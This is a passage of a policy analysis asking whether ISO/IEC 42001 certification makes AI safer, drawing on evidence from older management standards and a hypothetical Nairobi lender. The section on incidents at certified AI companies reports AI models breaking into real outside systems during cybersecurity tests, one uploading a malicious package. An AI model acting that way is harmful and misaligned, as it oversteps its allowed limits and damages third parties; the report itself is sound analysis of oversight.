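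Harm from AI can also be hard to see. The 12-point gap appears only when someone compares thousands of decisions, and the lender holds the data. A rejected applicant sees only their own refusal and rarely knows enough to complain, so the certification body is less likely to hear of the problem.

AI can also write much of the paperwork that an AI management system needs. If this cuts the cost of paper compliance in the model above from 30 to 5, careless firms fake compliance unless the chance of getting caught is above 0.63, up from 0.47. The careful firm now fakes it at any chance below 0.37, up from 0.2, so an auditor with a 0.3 chance of catching it no longer deters it.

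The same technology could reduce the cost of actually following the standard, for example by writing the code for a fairness test. If both costs fell equally, the careful firm would make the same choice. But someone still has to act on the results, and turning down fewer women may mean changing a model that makes money.

Computer records can make faking compliance harder. A factory cannot re-measure its past emissions, but a lender that kept its old model and the applications it received can rerun its past decisions, so an auditor could recheck the approval rates for any date. Timestamps can also show that someone created four quarterly reports on the same afternoon.

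This works best for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, as many credit-scoring models do. A chatbot may answer differently each time, and its supplier may replace the underlying model without keeping the old one. The lender also controls its own logs and could delete or alter them. The logs would be safer if the lender had to send a copy of each entry to someone else when it was recorded, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not require this, and a firm can exclude the control on event logs if it gives reasons.

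Organisations can probably fake compliance more easily for AI than for chimney smoke when the auditor only reads documents, and less easily when the auditor can rerun the system. How easily they can fake it therefore depends largely on whether auditors have access to the data and model, and the skill to use them.

### Early evidence on ISO/IEC 42001

*TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few detailed accounts of a firm putting ISO/IEC 42001 into practice. TVS Supply Chain Solutions, a logistics company in northern England, had built an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using its documents and computer code. Around the same time, the company decided to set up an AI management system based on the standard.

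The company began by comparing the standard's clauses with its existing management systems for information security, quality, workplace safety, business continuity and the environment. It concluded that the new work should focus on AI risks, monitoring and continual improvement. It could build on existing routines for the rest, including leadership, responsibilities and staff training. Such overlap should make real use of the standard more likely, although it could also tempt a company to add "AI" to the titles of old documents and change nothing else.

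Between March and June 2025, TVS's monitoring system tracked how many people used the assistant, how many questions they asked and how long they waited for answers. The company also held 24 interviews with IT staff. Sixteen people said the assistant was useful for finding information, but 13 said its answers lacked technical detail. Eight raised concerns, including job security, distrust of AI and the possible disclosure of client information. TVS used the feedback to plan improvements to the assistant.

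The monitoring focused more on how much people used the assistant than on whether its answers were correct. The number of questions, the number of users and the waiting times would look good even if the assistant regularly gave wrong answers. The company regarded these figures as a starting point for measuring performance and safety, but they illustrate what a firm can choose to monitor when a standard leaves the choice open.

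The study is also limited because company employees helped write it and the interviews covered only the IT department. It neither reports whether TVS was certified nor compares the company's practice before and after it started using the standard. An internal assistant for a logistics firm is a much easier case than software that decides who gets a loan.

One of the company's motives was to prepare for the EU's AI Act, and the paper wrongly describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a harmonised standard. Other firms may be making the same mistake. A company that adopts the standard expecting a presumption of conformity could lose interest when it learns that it also needs EN 18286.

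Muhammad and colleagues mention two other studies, one in logistics and one in a clinical setting, that reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after firms implemented the standard. Better resilience would suggest that the organisations changed internally. Gains in reputation and trust are much weaker evidence, because a firm that only pretends to follow the standard hopes for them too.

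No study yet seems to compare what firms certified to ISO/IEC 42001 have promised with what they do. A researcher could start by counting how many of the quarterly checks in a sample of AI management systems took place on time, and asking whether the results ever led anyone to change a model.

### Can ceremony become real?

Some scholars think this account is too pessimistic. A firm that adopts a standard for show still has to write a policy, name someone to carry it out and repeat its promises in public. Employees may take those promises seriously, and customers may cite them when they complain. Over time, the firm can find it easier to keep its promises than to keep explaining why it hasn't.

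*From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) describes a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formal budgeting procedure under outside pressure, while its leaders went on making the real decisions in the old way. To appear to follow the procedure, the agency recruited people who could produce the analyses it required. These recruits tended to believe in the procedure, and as they became more numerous and influential, the agency began to use it.

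Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert (2012) studied a second example, the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for managing the social and environmental risks of large projects that banks finance. Critics had dismissed the banks' commitments as publicity. The researchers' interviews suggested that these public commitments gradually constrained the banks, because campaigners and staff could hold them to what they had said. The researchers called this "creeping commitment".

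These cases show that ceremonial adoption can turn into real use, but not how often it does, because researchers who look for such a change will naturally write about the places where they found it. The hospital study cannot show how often it happens either, because its model kept each hospital in the same group for all nine years.

The change also needs people who know about the promise and have some power. The employees in Tilcsik's agency eventually gained influence over its budget, and campaigners could embarrass the banks. At the Nairobi lender, this person would most likely be an analyst hired to write the impact assessments, who notices the 12-point gap and keeps raising it with the manager. A rejected applicant can do much less because the lender does not have to show her the assessment.

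## Whether certification improves safety

Even if the analyst wins the argument and the Nairobi lender begins to follow the standard in earnest, applicants gain only if the model's decisions improve. Researchers have looked for such improvements among firms certified to older standards by measuring injuries, pollution and breaches of the law. Some of this work is careful, but all of it must account for the fact that firms choose whether to get certified.

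### The selection effect

Firms that seek a certificate may be larger, richer or more cautious than firms that don't, and might have had fewer accidents anyway. Researchers call this kind of pre-existing difference a selection effect. It can also make certification look less effective than it is, when firms with bad records seek certificates to reassure customers.

These invented figures for two groups of helmet factories show the problem:

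| Injuries per 100 workers | Before certification | After certification |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that got certified | 5 | 4 |
| Factories that did not | 7 | 6 |

A buyer who looks only at the last column will see a third fewer injuries at the certified factories. But the gap was just as wide before anyone had a certificate, and both groups improved by the same amount. The estimated effect of certification is the change in the certified group minus the change in the other:

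(4 - 5) - (6 - 7) = 0

This before-and-after comparison, which economists call difference-in-differences, removes any constant difference between the groups. It does not separate the effect of certification from the effects of other changes at the certified factories around the same time. A new manager who cares about safety might apply for the certificate and replace the most dangerous machines in the same year. And if a factory applies after an unusually bad year, its injuries would probably have fallen anyway.

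Another method, matching, pairs each certified factory with an uncertified one of similar size, industry and injury record. Many studies match on a propensity score, the estimated probability that a factory with given characteristics would get certified. Matching can only use characteristics that appear in the data, and few datasets record how seriously a manager takes safety.

Some studies use an instrument, a factor that makes certification more likely but has no other influence on the outcome. Suppose a motorcycle company demanded certificates only from helmet suppliers with odd account numbers. If those suppliers later had fewer injuries than the even-numbered ones, the demand for certificates would be the likely reason. Real instruments are rarely this arbitrary. If the company had instead picked its largest suppliers, their size could also have affected injuries.

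If safer factories are the ones that get certified, a certificate helps buyers find them, even if certification changed nothing in those factories. This selection effect doesn't help a government that wants a standard to replace a law, because it leaves the dangerous factories unchanged.

### Workplace injuries

The most encouraging result concerns OHSAS 18001, the British safety standard that ISO 45001 later replaced. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined records from some of the world's largest certification bodies with US government injury data for individual workplaces from 1995 to 2016.

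The study found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. It used matching and a before-and-after comparison to separate this selection effect from the effect of the certificate. It estimated that certification cut cases of injury and illness by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

This is fairly good evidence, but some workplaces may have hired safety-minded managers shortly before certification, which could explain part of the fall in injuries. Employers also record their own injuries, so some of the fall could come from reporting fewer of them. The sample was modest, at roughly 300 certified workplaces according to *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*, from BSI, which sells certification. The title goes beyond what a study of injuries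 in one country can support.

ISO 9001 has a weaker link to safety, as expected of a quality standard. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared firms that adopted it with firms that did not, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Injury rates fell slightly among the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. The adopters may have prevented some minor injuries but few of the expensive ones.

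The adopters were also far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster in sales, jobs and pay. Certification may have helped, but such a large difference in survival suggests that some adopters were better run from the start, in ways the matching missed. If so, better management could also explain part of the small fall in injuries.

In Spain, firms in dangerous industries were more likely to be certified. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, used a government survey of 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 had an OHSAS 18001 certificate. In construction, 45% of firms were certified and there were about 150 minor accidents per 1,000 employees. In public administration and education, 29% were certified and there were 18 minor accidents per 1,000 employees. Across 51 smaller industry groups, the correlation between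 the share of certified firms and the rate of minor accidents was 0.63.

The overall comparison gives a confusing picture:

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant, and certification is unlikely to have caused the extra deaths at certified firms. The figures appear to be averages of each firm's rate, so a single death at a firm with five employees counts as 200 per 1,000. A few deaths at very small firms could therefore account for the whole difference.

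After the researchers allowed for sector and size, certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents. But certification, sector and size together explained less than 5% of the variation between firms. The survey covered one period, so it cannot show whether accidents fell after certification. More than a third of the firms counted as certified, which is surprisingly high given that more than a quarter had fewer than ten employees, so some managers may have confused OHSAS 18001 with another kind of safety audit.

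Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues also reviewed the rest of the literature on OHSAS 18001, which tends to find a benefit but includes many small studies. Studies of 211 American manufacturers and of 149 Spanish firms found better safety among certified companies. Studies of four Colombian and six Iranian companies found no such improvement, but samples that small could easily fail to show one.

### Pollution and compliance with the law

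Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), asked whether ISO 14001 helps factories obey environmental law. They studied 3,709 American facilities with significant air pollution, of which 151 (4%) were certified by December 2001. For each facility, they counted the months in 2000 and 2001 when regulators listed it as out of compliance with clean air rules.

To account for selection, they first estimated how likely each facility was to join, using its size, emissions, past violations, inspections and neighbourhood. Facilities with middling compliance records were the most likely to join, while those always or never in compliance were the least likely. They then used a second equation to estimate the effect of certification on compliance, correcting for unobserved factors that might influence both. They estimated that certification reduced the time facilities spent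 out of compliance by about seven percentage points, or roughly 25 days a year.

The uncorrected gap is much smaller. Potoski and Prakash report that certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified ones 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. These figures look doubtful, because Potoski and Prakash also give 11.4% as the average for all 3,709 facilities. Since 96% of those were uncertified, the uncertified average must be close to 11.4%. The two figures may have been swapped, in which case certified facilities had the slightly worse record.

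Most of the 25 days therefore comes from the statistical correction. Under the model, the certified facilities would have been out of compliance almost a fifth of the time without certification, far more than the others. This is possible if troubled facilities joined to improve, but the estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

Potoski and Prakash assume that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to join ISO 14001. They defend this by arguing that clean air rules mostly specify equipment and paperwork rather than amounts of pollution. But a plant with high emissions might have more equipment that can break the rules. They report that their results do not depend on this assumption, and several other versions of the model gave similar answers, though all of them used the same facilities. Another weakness is that some facilities may have been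 certified partway through the two years in which the researchers measured compliance.

The effect was smaller among facilities with perfect past records, which had less to improve. Potoski and Prakash think the outside audits help explain the result. They contrast ISO 14001 with Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own management programme, which did not appear to reduce its members' pollution. They say they are not claiming that voluntary standards can replace mandatory rules, or that ISO 14001 would work as well if those rules were weaker.

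A factory can improve its compliance, for example by filing its paperwork on time, without reducing its emissions. A companion study of emissions at more than 3,000 American facilities, Potoski (2005), found that certified facilities cut them more than uncertified ones, after similar corrections for selection.

*The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* (2016) followed 66 Swedish manufacturers with an ISO 14001 management system and 50 without one over 12 years. After accounting for how fast the adopters had been improving beforehand, the study found no significant difference between the groups in how their rate of improvement changed in any of six environmental areas. The adopters seemed to do better on energy and waste, and the others on air pollution. With only 116 firms, the study could have missed a modest effect, but it shows that ISO 14001 did not greatly improve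 the environmental performance of Swedish industry.

Arimura, Darnall and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance*, offer two explanations for such conflicts. One is that the effect varies by country and by type of pollution. They suggest that ISO 14001 may work better where a firm can clearly save money, and on environmental impacts that the law regulates only indirectly. The other is that the usual statistical instruments may not fully remove the selection problem, so some studies could be reporting a selection effect as a benefit of certification.

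Firm size may also matter. *The ISO 14001 standard and firms' environmental performance*, an instrumental-variable study of American makers of transport equipment, found that certification might reduce on-site pollution at large firms. It concluded that other incentives or regulation might be necessary for small firms and for off-site pollution. This suggests that certification alone may not be enough for small firms such as Kenya's AI startups.

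It is also unclear whether the certificate adds anything to the management system. Darnall and Kim's *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements?* (2012) used a 2003 survey of 4,187 factory managers in seven countries. Managers reported environmental improvements under certified systems, complete systems without a certificate, and even systems with parts missing. Certified systems were linked to improvement in more areas, such as water, waste and air.

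A small firm might therefore get some of the benefit without paying for an audit. But the managers rated their own factories on a five-point scale, and a manager who has just spent a year on an environmental management system may overrate its results. Only about a quarter of those who received the survey answered it.

Together, the plant-level studies make it plausible that certification has a modest average benefit, particularly for injuries. They do not show that a certificate reliably makes a given factory safe. The averages include firms that adopt the standard only for show, so the benefit may be larger at firms that follow it.

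### Information security

There is little evidence on whether ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard most similar to the AI standard, improves safety. Most researchers have asked why firms adopt it or whether it pays. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen review this work in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (2026). They describe two studies, of 32 and 25 companies, that found no significant gain in share price after certification, and a third, of 111 announcements, that found a gain. A fourth, of 143 companies listed in the United States, linked certification to higher profits and productivity.

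*The stock market impact of information security* (2019) compared ISO/IEC 27001 with Cyber Essentials, a simpler British scheme. Share prices rose after firms received Cyber Essentials certificates and fell after they received ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. Investors may have reacted to the cost of the larger standard, or to the government contracts that Cyber Essentials opens up, so the price changes do not show that the simpler scheme protects data better.

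None of these studies measures the effect of certification on breaches. Garg and colleagues come a little closer by examining whether certification reduces the fall in a company's share price after a breach, when customers' data has already been exposed.

In a student thesis, Pandey compared certified and uncertified organisations using 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. The thesis identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas of the standard most relevant to preventing breaches. This may help a security manager decide where to look first, but it cannot show whether certification reduces breaches, because every organisation in the sample had been breached. For example, ten certified organisations among the 40 would be a bad sign for certification if a tenth of similar organisations held certificates, but a good sign if half did.

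Breaches are also harder to count than injuries. A management system that improves both security and monitoring can make a company look less secure. Suppose an uncertified company suffers 15 breaches and notices 40% of them, while a certified one suffers 10 and notices 80%. The certified company will report eight breaches and the uncertified one six.

The hospital study by Angst and colleagues used real breach records, but it measured security technologies, not ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. About two decades after the standard came out, there seems to be no convincing estimate of how many breaches it prevents. The effect of ISO/IEC 42001 on safety could easily go unmeasured too if researchers study its effect on share prices instead because that data is easy to download.

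### Incidents at certified AI companies

No published study seems to have measured the effect of ISO/IEC 42001 on incidents, errors or bias. The available evidence is a set of incidents at well-known companies. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company's staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

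Anda Bologa's list of certificate holders for CEPA includes Anthropic and Google Cloud but not Meta, which does not seem to have announced a certificate. It is unclear whether either certificate covered the tests. Google's belongs to its cloud business, whose management system need not cover the staff who test a model's hacking skills. Anthropic's testing is more likely to be covered because its main business is its models, but a company can leave an activity out of scope, as the lender did with its credit-scoring model.

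If the tests were in scope, the incidents would show that a certified company can have a serious failure, which is unsurprising because the standard covers only management. A second misconfiguration of the same kind would concern an auditor more than the first, because it would suggest that the company had not followed up the first as clause 10 requires.

The incidents alone cannot show whether certification made such failures more or less likely, because nobody has published the total number of tests run at certified and uncertified companies. If certified companies had four break-ins in 10,000 tests and uncertified ones had two in 1,000 comparable tests, the certified companies would have more incidents but a fifth of the rate.

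The number of publicly known cases also depends on what companies detect and disclose. Anthropic's four cases are public because the company looked for and reported them. A company that kept poor logs might never find out what its model had done, and one without a reporting procedure might not disclose what it found. With only three companies, two of them apparently certified, even perfect records would be very weak evidence about the standard's effect.

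### How far factory results carry over to AI

The 20% fall in injuries is the best reason to hope that ISO/IEC 42001 will make AI safer, but it came from workplaces where conditions favored a management system. When a worker's hand gets caught in a press, the manager finds out within minutes, can see which machine did it, and can fit a guard and count injuries again next year. American employers must also record serious injuries by law, and they pay for many of them through insurance premiums and lost working time.

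The Nairobi lender gets none of this feedback automatically. A woman whom the model wrongly turns down borrows elsewhere or goes without a loan, and her loss does not appear in the lender's accounts. The lender cannot tell which refusals were mistakes, because it sees repayment records only for the people it approved.

The lender may not gain by fixing the gap, either. If the model underrates women who would have repaid, fixing it will bring in good customers. That benefit resembles the clear cost savings that Arimura and colleagues think make ISO 14001 more effective. But if the fairer model is less profitable, the management system gives the lender no financial reason to adopt it.

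Lenders make enough decisions for researchers to measure bias precisely. With 10,000 male and 10,000 female applicants, an analyst could measure the 12-point gap to within about 1.4 points. Lenders probably already have the data to show whether certification narrows such gaps.

Rare, severe failures are the opposite case: conspicuous when they happen, but too infrequent for a comparison. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level of significance. If uncertified organisations have a events a year on average and certified ones b, and events occur independently, each group needs roughly this many organisation-years, meaning one organisation observed for one year:

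n = 7.84 × (a + b) / (a - b)²

The next table applies the formula to a 20% reduction in two invented cases.

| | Events a year without certification | Events a year with certification | Organisation-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries at a large factory | 10 | 8 | 35 |
| Severe failures at an AI company | 0.01 | 0.008 | About 35,000 |

A real injury study would need more than 35 factories, because factories differ in ways the formula leaves out. But the rows would still differ a thousandfold. There may not be 35,000 organisations with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, let alone 35,000 that build AI capable of a severe failure. AI also changes so quickly that ten years of data on the same company would cover several very different technologies.

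Researchers could count near misses instead. A test environment that turns out to have an internet connection is a near miss even if the model never uses it, and such faults are presumably far more common than break-ins. But preventing common faults does not always prevent disasters. Similarly, the Californian firms had slightly fewer injuries, but their injury costs were no lower.

### The study that would settle the matter

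A randomised trial would remove the selection effect, and one looks feasible for credit scoring. The development banks that lend across East Africa could offer to pay for ISO/IEC 42001 certification at 130 digital lenders. Experienced AI auditors are scarce, so a lottery could decide which half goes first, while the rest wait 18 months. Since every lender in the study would want a certificate and chance would decide the order, the two halves should differ only in when they are certified.

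The researchers would take the same measurements at all 130 lenders before the lottery and every quarter afterwards. The main measures would be approval gaps between men and women, error rates and complaints. An independent team would need to collect the figures directly from the lenders' records, so that certified firms don't look worse just because they notice more of their own faults. The lenders could also approve a small random sample of borderline applicants whom the model would have refused, to see how many repay.

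If approval gaps typically vary by about six points from one lender to the next, and certification narrows them by three points, each half needs about 63 lenders. If adoption were partly ceremonial, and only half of the certified lenders followed the standard, the average effect would fall to 1.5 points and each half would need about 250 lenders. The researchers should therefore also record which lenders carried out the promised checks, so that they can tell a standard that does not work from one that few lenders followed.

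Another group could get the certificate and also have a maximum approval gap written into the loan contract with the development banks. The trial might well show that the certificate alone changes little and the limit changes a lot, which would be the most useful result for a government deciding whether it can do without a law.

Such a trial would take perhaps three years and apply mainly to lending. It would not show whether certification prevents rare disasters at the largest AI companies, which are too few to randomise. For these companies, the best available approach is probably a shared register in which they report incidents, near misses and the number of tests they run, whether or not they are certified.

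Peru may provide an earlier but rougher answer. Its decree applies to regional governments and public universities a year before it applies to the larger municipalities, so researchers could compare how the two groups' AI systems change during that year. The answer would be rough because the groups differ in many ways and because the comparison would test the effect of the mandate, not of certification, which the decree does not require. Researchers would also need figures on errors and bias from before the first group's deadline in September 2027, so they have about nine months to collect them.

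## What is missing when no regulator stands behind the certificate

Most studies of injuries and pollution come from the United States and western Europe, where government inspectors visit both certified and uncertified factories. Kenya has no AI inspectors. A certificate might do more good there because firms have more left to fix, or it might do less because no public authority checks that certified firms keep their promises. There is evidence for both views.

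### Cleaner air where the rules are lax

The best evidence that a standard can make up for weak law comes from Potoski and Prakash (2014), *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*. They followed 159 countries from 1991 to 2005 and tested whether pollution fell as more of a country's firms got ISO 14001 certificates, and whether any effect depended on how strict the country's environmental rules were. ISO published the standard in 1996, so the data include five years before any firm could be certified.

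They measured air pollution by sulphur dioxide, which comes mainly from burning coal and oil and from smelting metal. They measured water pollution, for which they had data on only 73 countries, by biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that microbes consume as they break down organic waste. When this demand is high, fish can suffocate.

| | Lax environmental rules | Strict environmental rules |
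|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide in the air | Certificates reduced emissions | No effect |
| Organic waste in water | No effect | No effect |

In *Research Frontiers in Comparative and International Environmental Politics*, Cao, Milner and colleagues (2014) attribute the difference between lax and strict countries to the cost of improving. Under strict rules, a smelter has probably fitted filters already, and cutting pollution further is expensive. Under lax rules, cheap improvements are still available, so a management system that makes managers look for them can achieve more.

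The effect is fairly small. In a companion study of 138 countries, Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that 1% more certificates went with about 0.064% less sulphur dioxide. If that relationship also holds for larger changes, multiplying the number of certificates by m would change emissions to this share of their old level:

m^(-0.064)

Doubling the number of certificates would cut emissions by about 4%, and a tenfold increase would cut them by about 14%. These figures are averages across countries with strict and lax regulation, so the effect is presumably larger where regulation is lax.

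The formula is also a reason for caution, because it predicts the same 14% cut whether a country goes from 10 certificates to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. Ninety more certified factories could hardly cut a country's sulphur dioxide by 14% unless they included its power stations and smelters. Some of the fall may have come from other changes, such as cleaner fuel or newer plants, though the researchers tried to account for them, and national totals can't show which factories made the cuts.

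Even if a standard does more good where law is weak, it may still do less good than law would. Suppose strict rules would cut a smelter's sulphur dioxide emissions from 100 tonnes a day to 30. Under lax rules, a certificate cuts them from 100 to 90, and under strict rules it leaves them at 30. The certificate achieves more in the lax country, but the smelter there still emits three times as much. A government deciding whether it can do without a law should compare the 90 tonnes emitted with only a certificate to the 30 emitted under strict rules.

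### Harm that outsiders notice

Potoski and Prakash think certificates reduced air pollution but not water pollution because firms concentrate on what the public notices. A firm that gets certified for its reputation gains little from fixing a problem nobody notices. Sulphur dioxide is colourless, but people can smell it and it contributes to haze, whereas organic waste in water may go unnoticed until fish die. Alternatively, the study may have missed a small effect on water pollution, since its water data covered fewer than half as many countries as its air data.

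Some AI failures are easy for outsiders to see. Cameras and witnesses record a driverless taxi that drags a pedestrian, and a customer can post a screenshot of an abusive chatbot. The lender's 12-point gap between men and women is less visible, like waste in a river. It is arguably even harder to detect than the waste, because anyone can test the water downstream, while the lender keeps its loan records on its own computers. If firms direct their management systems at what outsiders notice, the Nairobi lender will work on its chatbot before it works on the gap.

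Journalists can sometimes expose hidden harm. In 2016, ProPublica analysed software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The software wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk at almost twice the rate of white ones. The reporters got the scores of more than 7,000 people through Florida's public records law, which applied because a public authority held them. They could not have used that law to get a private lender's files.

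### Promises that firms keep when someone is watching

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised the US Environmental Protection Agency that they would look for and report their own violations in return for lower penalties. Short and Toffel examined which of these sites kept their promise.

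Sites were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with a history of breaking the rules were much less likely to keep it. The researchers concluded that self-regulation is useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

The first and last results are discouraging for a country without a regulator, because it has nobody to monitor firms and most needs to change those with the worst records. The result on threats is more encouraging for voluntary standards, because a lender that freely chooses ISO/IEC 42001 may take it more seriously than a ministry that adopts it under a decree, as in Peru. But all these sites were subject to the Clean Air Act, so the study cannot show how firms behave without such a law.

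Labour codes, which large retailers impose on the factories that supply them, allow a comparison between countries. The retailers pay for audits of compliance or require them. *Codes in Context* (Toffel, Short and Ouellet, 2014) analysed 44,383 audits by one company, covering 21,836 factories in 47 countries from 2004 to 2009. The average audit found 6.4 violations, such as child labour, excessive hours or unsafe conditions. The table gives the change in violations for an increase of one standard deviation in each factor, a measure of how much that factor typically varies.

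| Factor | Change in violations per audit |
|---|---|
| Press freedom in the factory's country | 1.71 fewer |
| Socially conscious public in the buyer's country | 0.99 fewer |
| Legal protection of collective labour rights in the factory's country | 0.41 fewer |
| International labour treaties ratified by the factory's country | 0.28 fewer (weak evidence) |
| Wealth of the buyer's country | 0.17 fewer |
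| International campaign groups in the factory's country | No clear difference |

The result for labour law is more convincing than its size suggests. Codes usually require factories to obey local law, so stricter law gives them more rules to break, yet auditors found fewer violations in countries with stricter law. The law index also covered the right to join a union and strike, which the researchers left out of their count of violations, so it may reflect a country's general treatment of workers more than the effect of any one statute.

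Press freedom had about four times the effect of labour law. Toffel and colleagues suspect that a free press helps uncover abuses and embarrass the factories responsible. Governments affect press freedom because they decide whether journalists can work safely. A country without an AI regulator but with a free press therefore has some outside check on certified firms, at least for harms that reporters can discover.

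Every factory in the data was subject to a code, so the study shows where factories met codes but not whether the codes improved anything. Countries with a free press may have had better factories to begin with.

In *Rules without Rights* (2018), the sociologist Tim Bartley compared forest certification and factory labour standards in Indonesia and China. He argued that private rules do not fill an empty space. Both countries already had officials, local laws and disputes over land and work, and these largely determined what a certificate could achieve.

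In Indonesia, villagers claimed land that the state had allocated to timber companies, and forest certifiers had to deal with the conflicts. Certification initially spread more easily in China, partly because villagers had less freedom to object. Chinese law also allows no unions outside the official federation. The labour standard SA8000 lets companies in such countries hold elections for worker representatives instead, so a Chinese factory could be certified even though its workers had no right to form an independent union.

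The number of certificates can be high because people have few rights. In a country where women have the right to challenge unequal lending, a certifier might have to examine a dispute about the lender's model. Without that right, the lender's file may contain no disputes, and the audit will go more smoothly.

### Responsible Care, with law behind it

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme operated alongside plenty of law. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, five years after gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes let each firm set its own targets, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. Members assessed their own progress, and at first the programme didn't require outside checks.

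In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members and non-members of the programme using emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and compared each facility with others of its size and type. Firms that were dirty for their sector were more likely to belong to the programme. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, although this difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between firms.

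Few firms joined or left during those years, so the stricter test was rather weak. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and instead used conditions at a company's other plants as an instrument for whether it joined the programme. For instance, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure should not directly change what its Louisiana plant emits.

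The analysis found no reduction in pollution. In several versions, members' toxic air pollution relative to their size was 7–9% higher than it would have been outside the programme. The average plant was cutting this figure by 6% a year, so joining would have cancelled about a year of progress.

The programme made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a study of 821 plants, found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. The programme may have done more for safety in the 1990s, when members appear to have had fewer accidents than comparable plants.

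Researchers have often blamed Responsible Care's poor record on the lack of audits and penalties, but the results since 2005 suggest that the lack of audits alone does not explain it. American law may instead have already forced most of the cheap improvements, as national law appears to have done in the strict countries of the 159-country study. Either way, a voluntary scheme may add nothing even where a regulator exists.

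### Where the evidence conflicts

The two studies conflict less than they appear to because they measured different things. The 159-country study estimated how much difference certificates made, while the labour study measured how good conditions were. A private standard could bring the biggest improvement to a badly governed country and still leave its factories worse than those elsewhere, like the smelter that emits 90 tonnes instead of 30.

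Two conflicts remain in the evidence. First, American sites kept their promises better under close inspection, yet certificates had no effect on sulphur dioxide in countries with strict rules. Second, that sulphur dioxide result is at odds with some studies of individual American plants, in which certified plants polluted less or broke fewer rules. National data could easily miss such an effect, because only a small share of plants held certificates. The plant studies may also partly reflect existing differences between the plants that sought certification and those that didn't.

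Law also affects which firms get certified. *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* found that foreign buyers and investors drove certification where regulation was poor. *Public authority and private rules*, a related study of ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, adds that where regulatory institutions work well, regulators also push firms to get certified. A country with no regulator lacks this second source of pressure, which could have pushed the Nairobi lender to get certified even though it has no foreign customers.

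Regulators can also use certificates. *Voluntary Regulations and Innovation* (Lim and Prakash, 2014) points out that voluntary programmes help officials tell which firms are serious about complying, so they can spend more time inspecting the others. In Kenya, a certificate might identify the lenders that least need attention, but the country has no AI inspector to visit the rest.

On balance, the evidence supports limited substitution. Certificates can bring some improvement where the law is lax, cheap fixes are still available and outsiders notice the harm. But the 159-country study compared lax rules with strict ones, not with no rules, and almost every country in it presumably had some environmental law. These studies give little reason to expect certificates to reduce an AI harm that is both hidden and unregulated.

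### Can a standard delay a law?

Firms may adopt voluntary rules partly to pre-empt or shape regulation, as Prakash describes. Responsible Care attracted the same suspicion. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite the researcher Givel, who read the trade association's confidential documents and concluded that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested whether firms can head off regulation by acting voluntarily in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). They ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can push for environmental rules. Participants read about industries whose firms had or had not taken voluntary steps to protect the environment, then said how much they wanted the government to act.

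Fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced support for stricter government rules in all three groups, even among the activists and officials, who might have been expected to recognise the tactic. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

The experiments measured survey responses, while a real campaign for a law lasts longer and includes opposing arguments. The experiments also concerned environmental programmes, so the effect could be larger or smaller for AI. But they suggest that a standard becomes a greater obstacle to law as it succeeds. A few certified technology companies would probably not satisfy Kenyan legislators. If every licensed lender held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a senator could more easily argue that the problem was solved, even if the 12-point gap was unchanged.

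There is no evidence that this has happened in Kenya, where the Senate committee that rejected the AI Bill gave other reasons.

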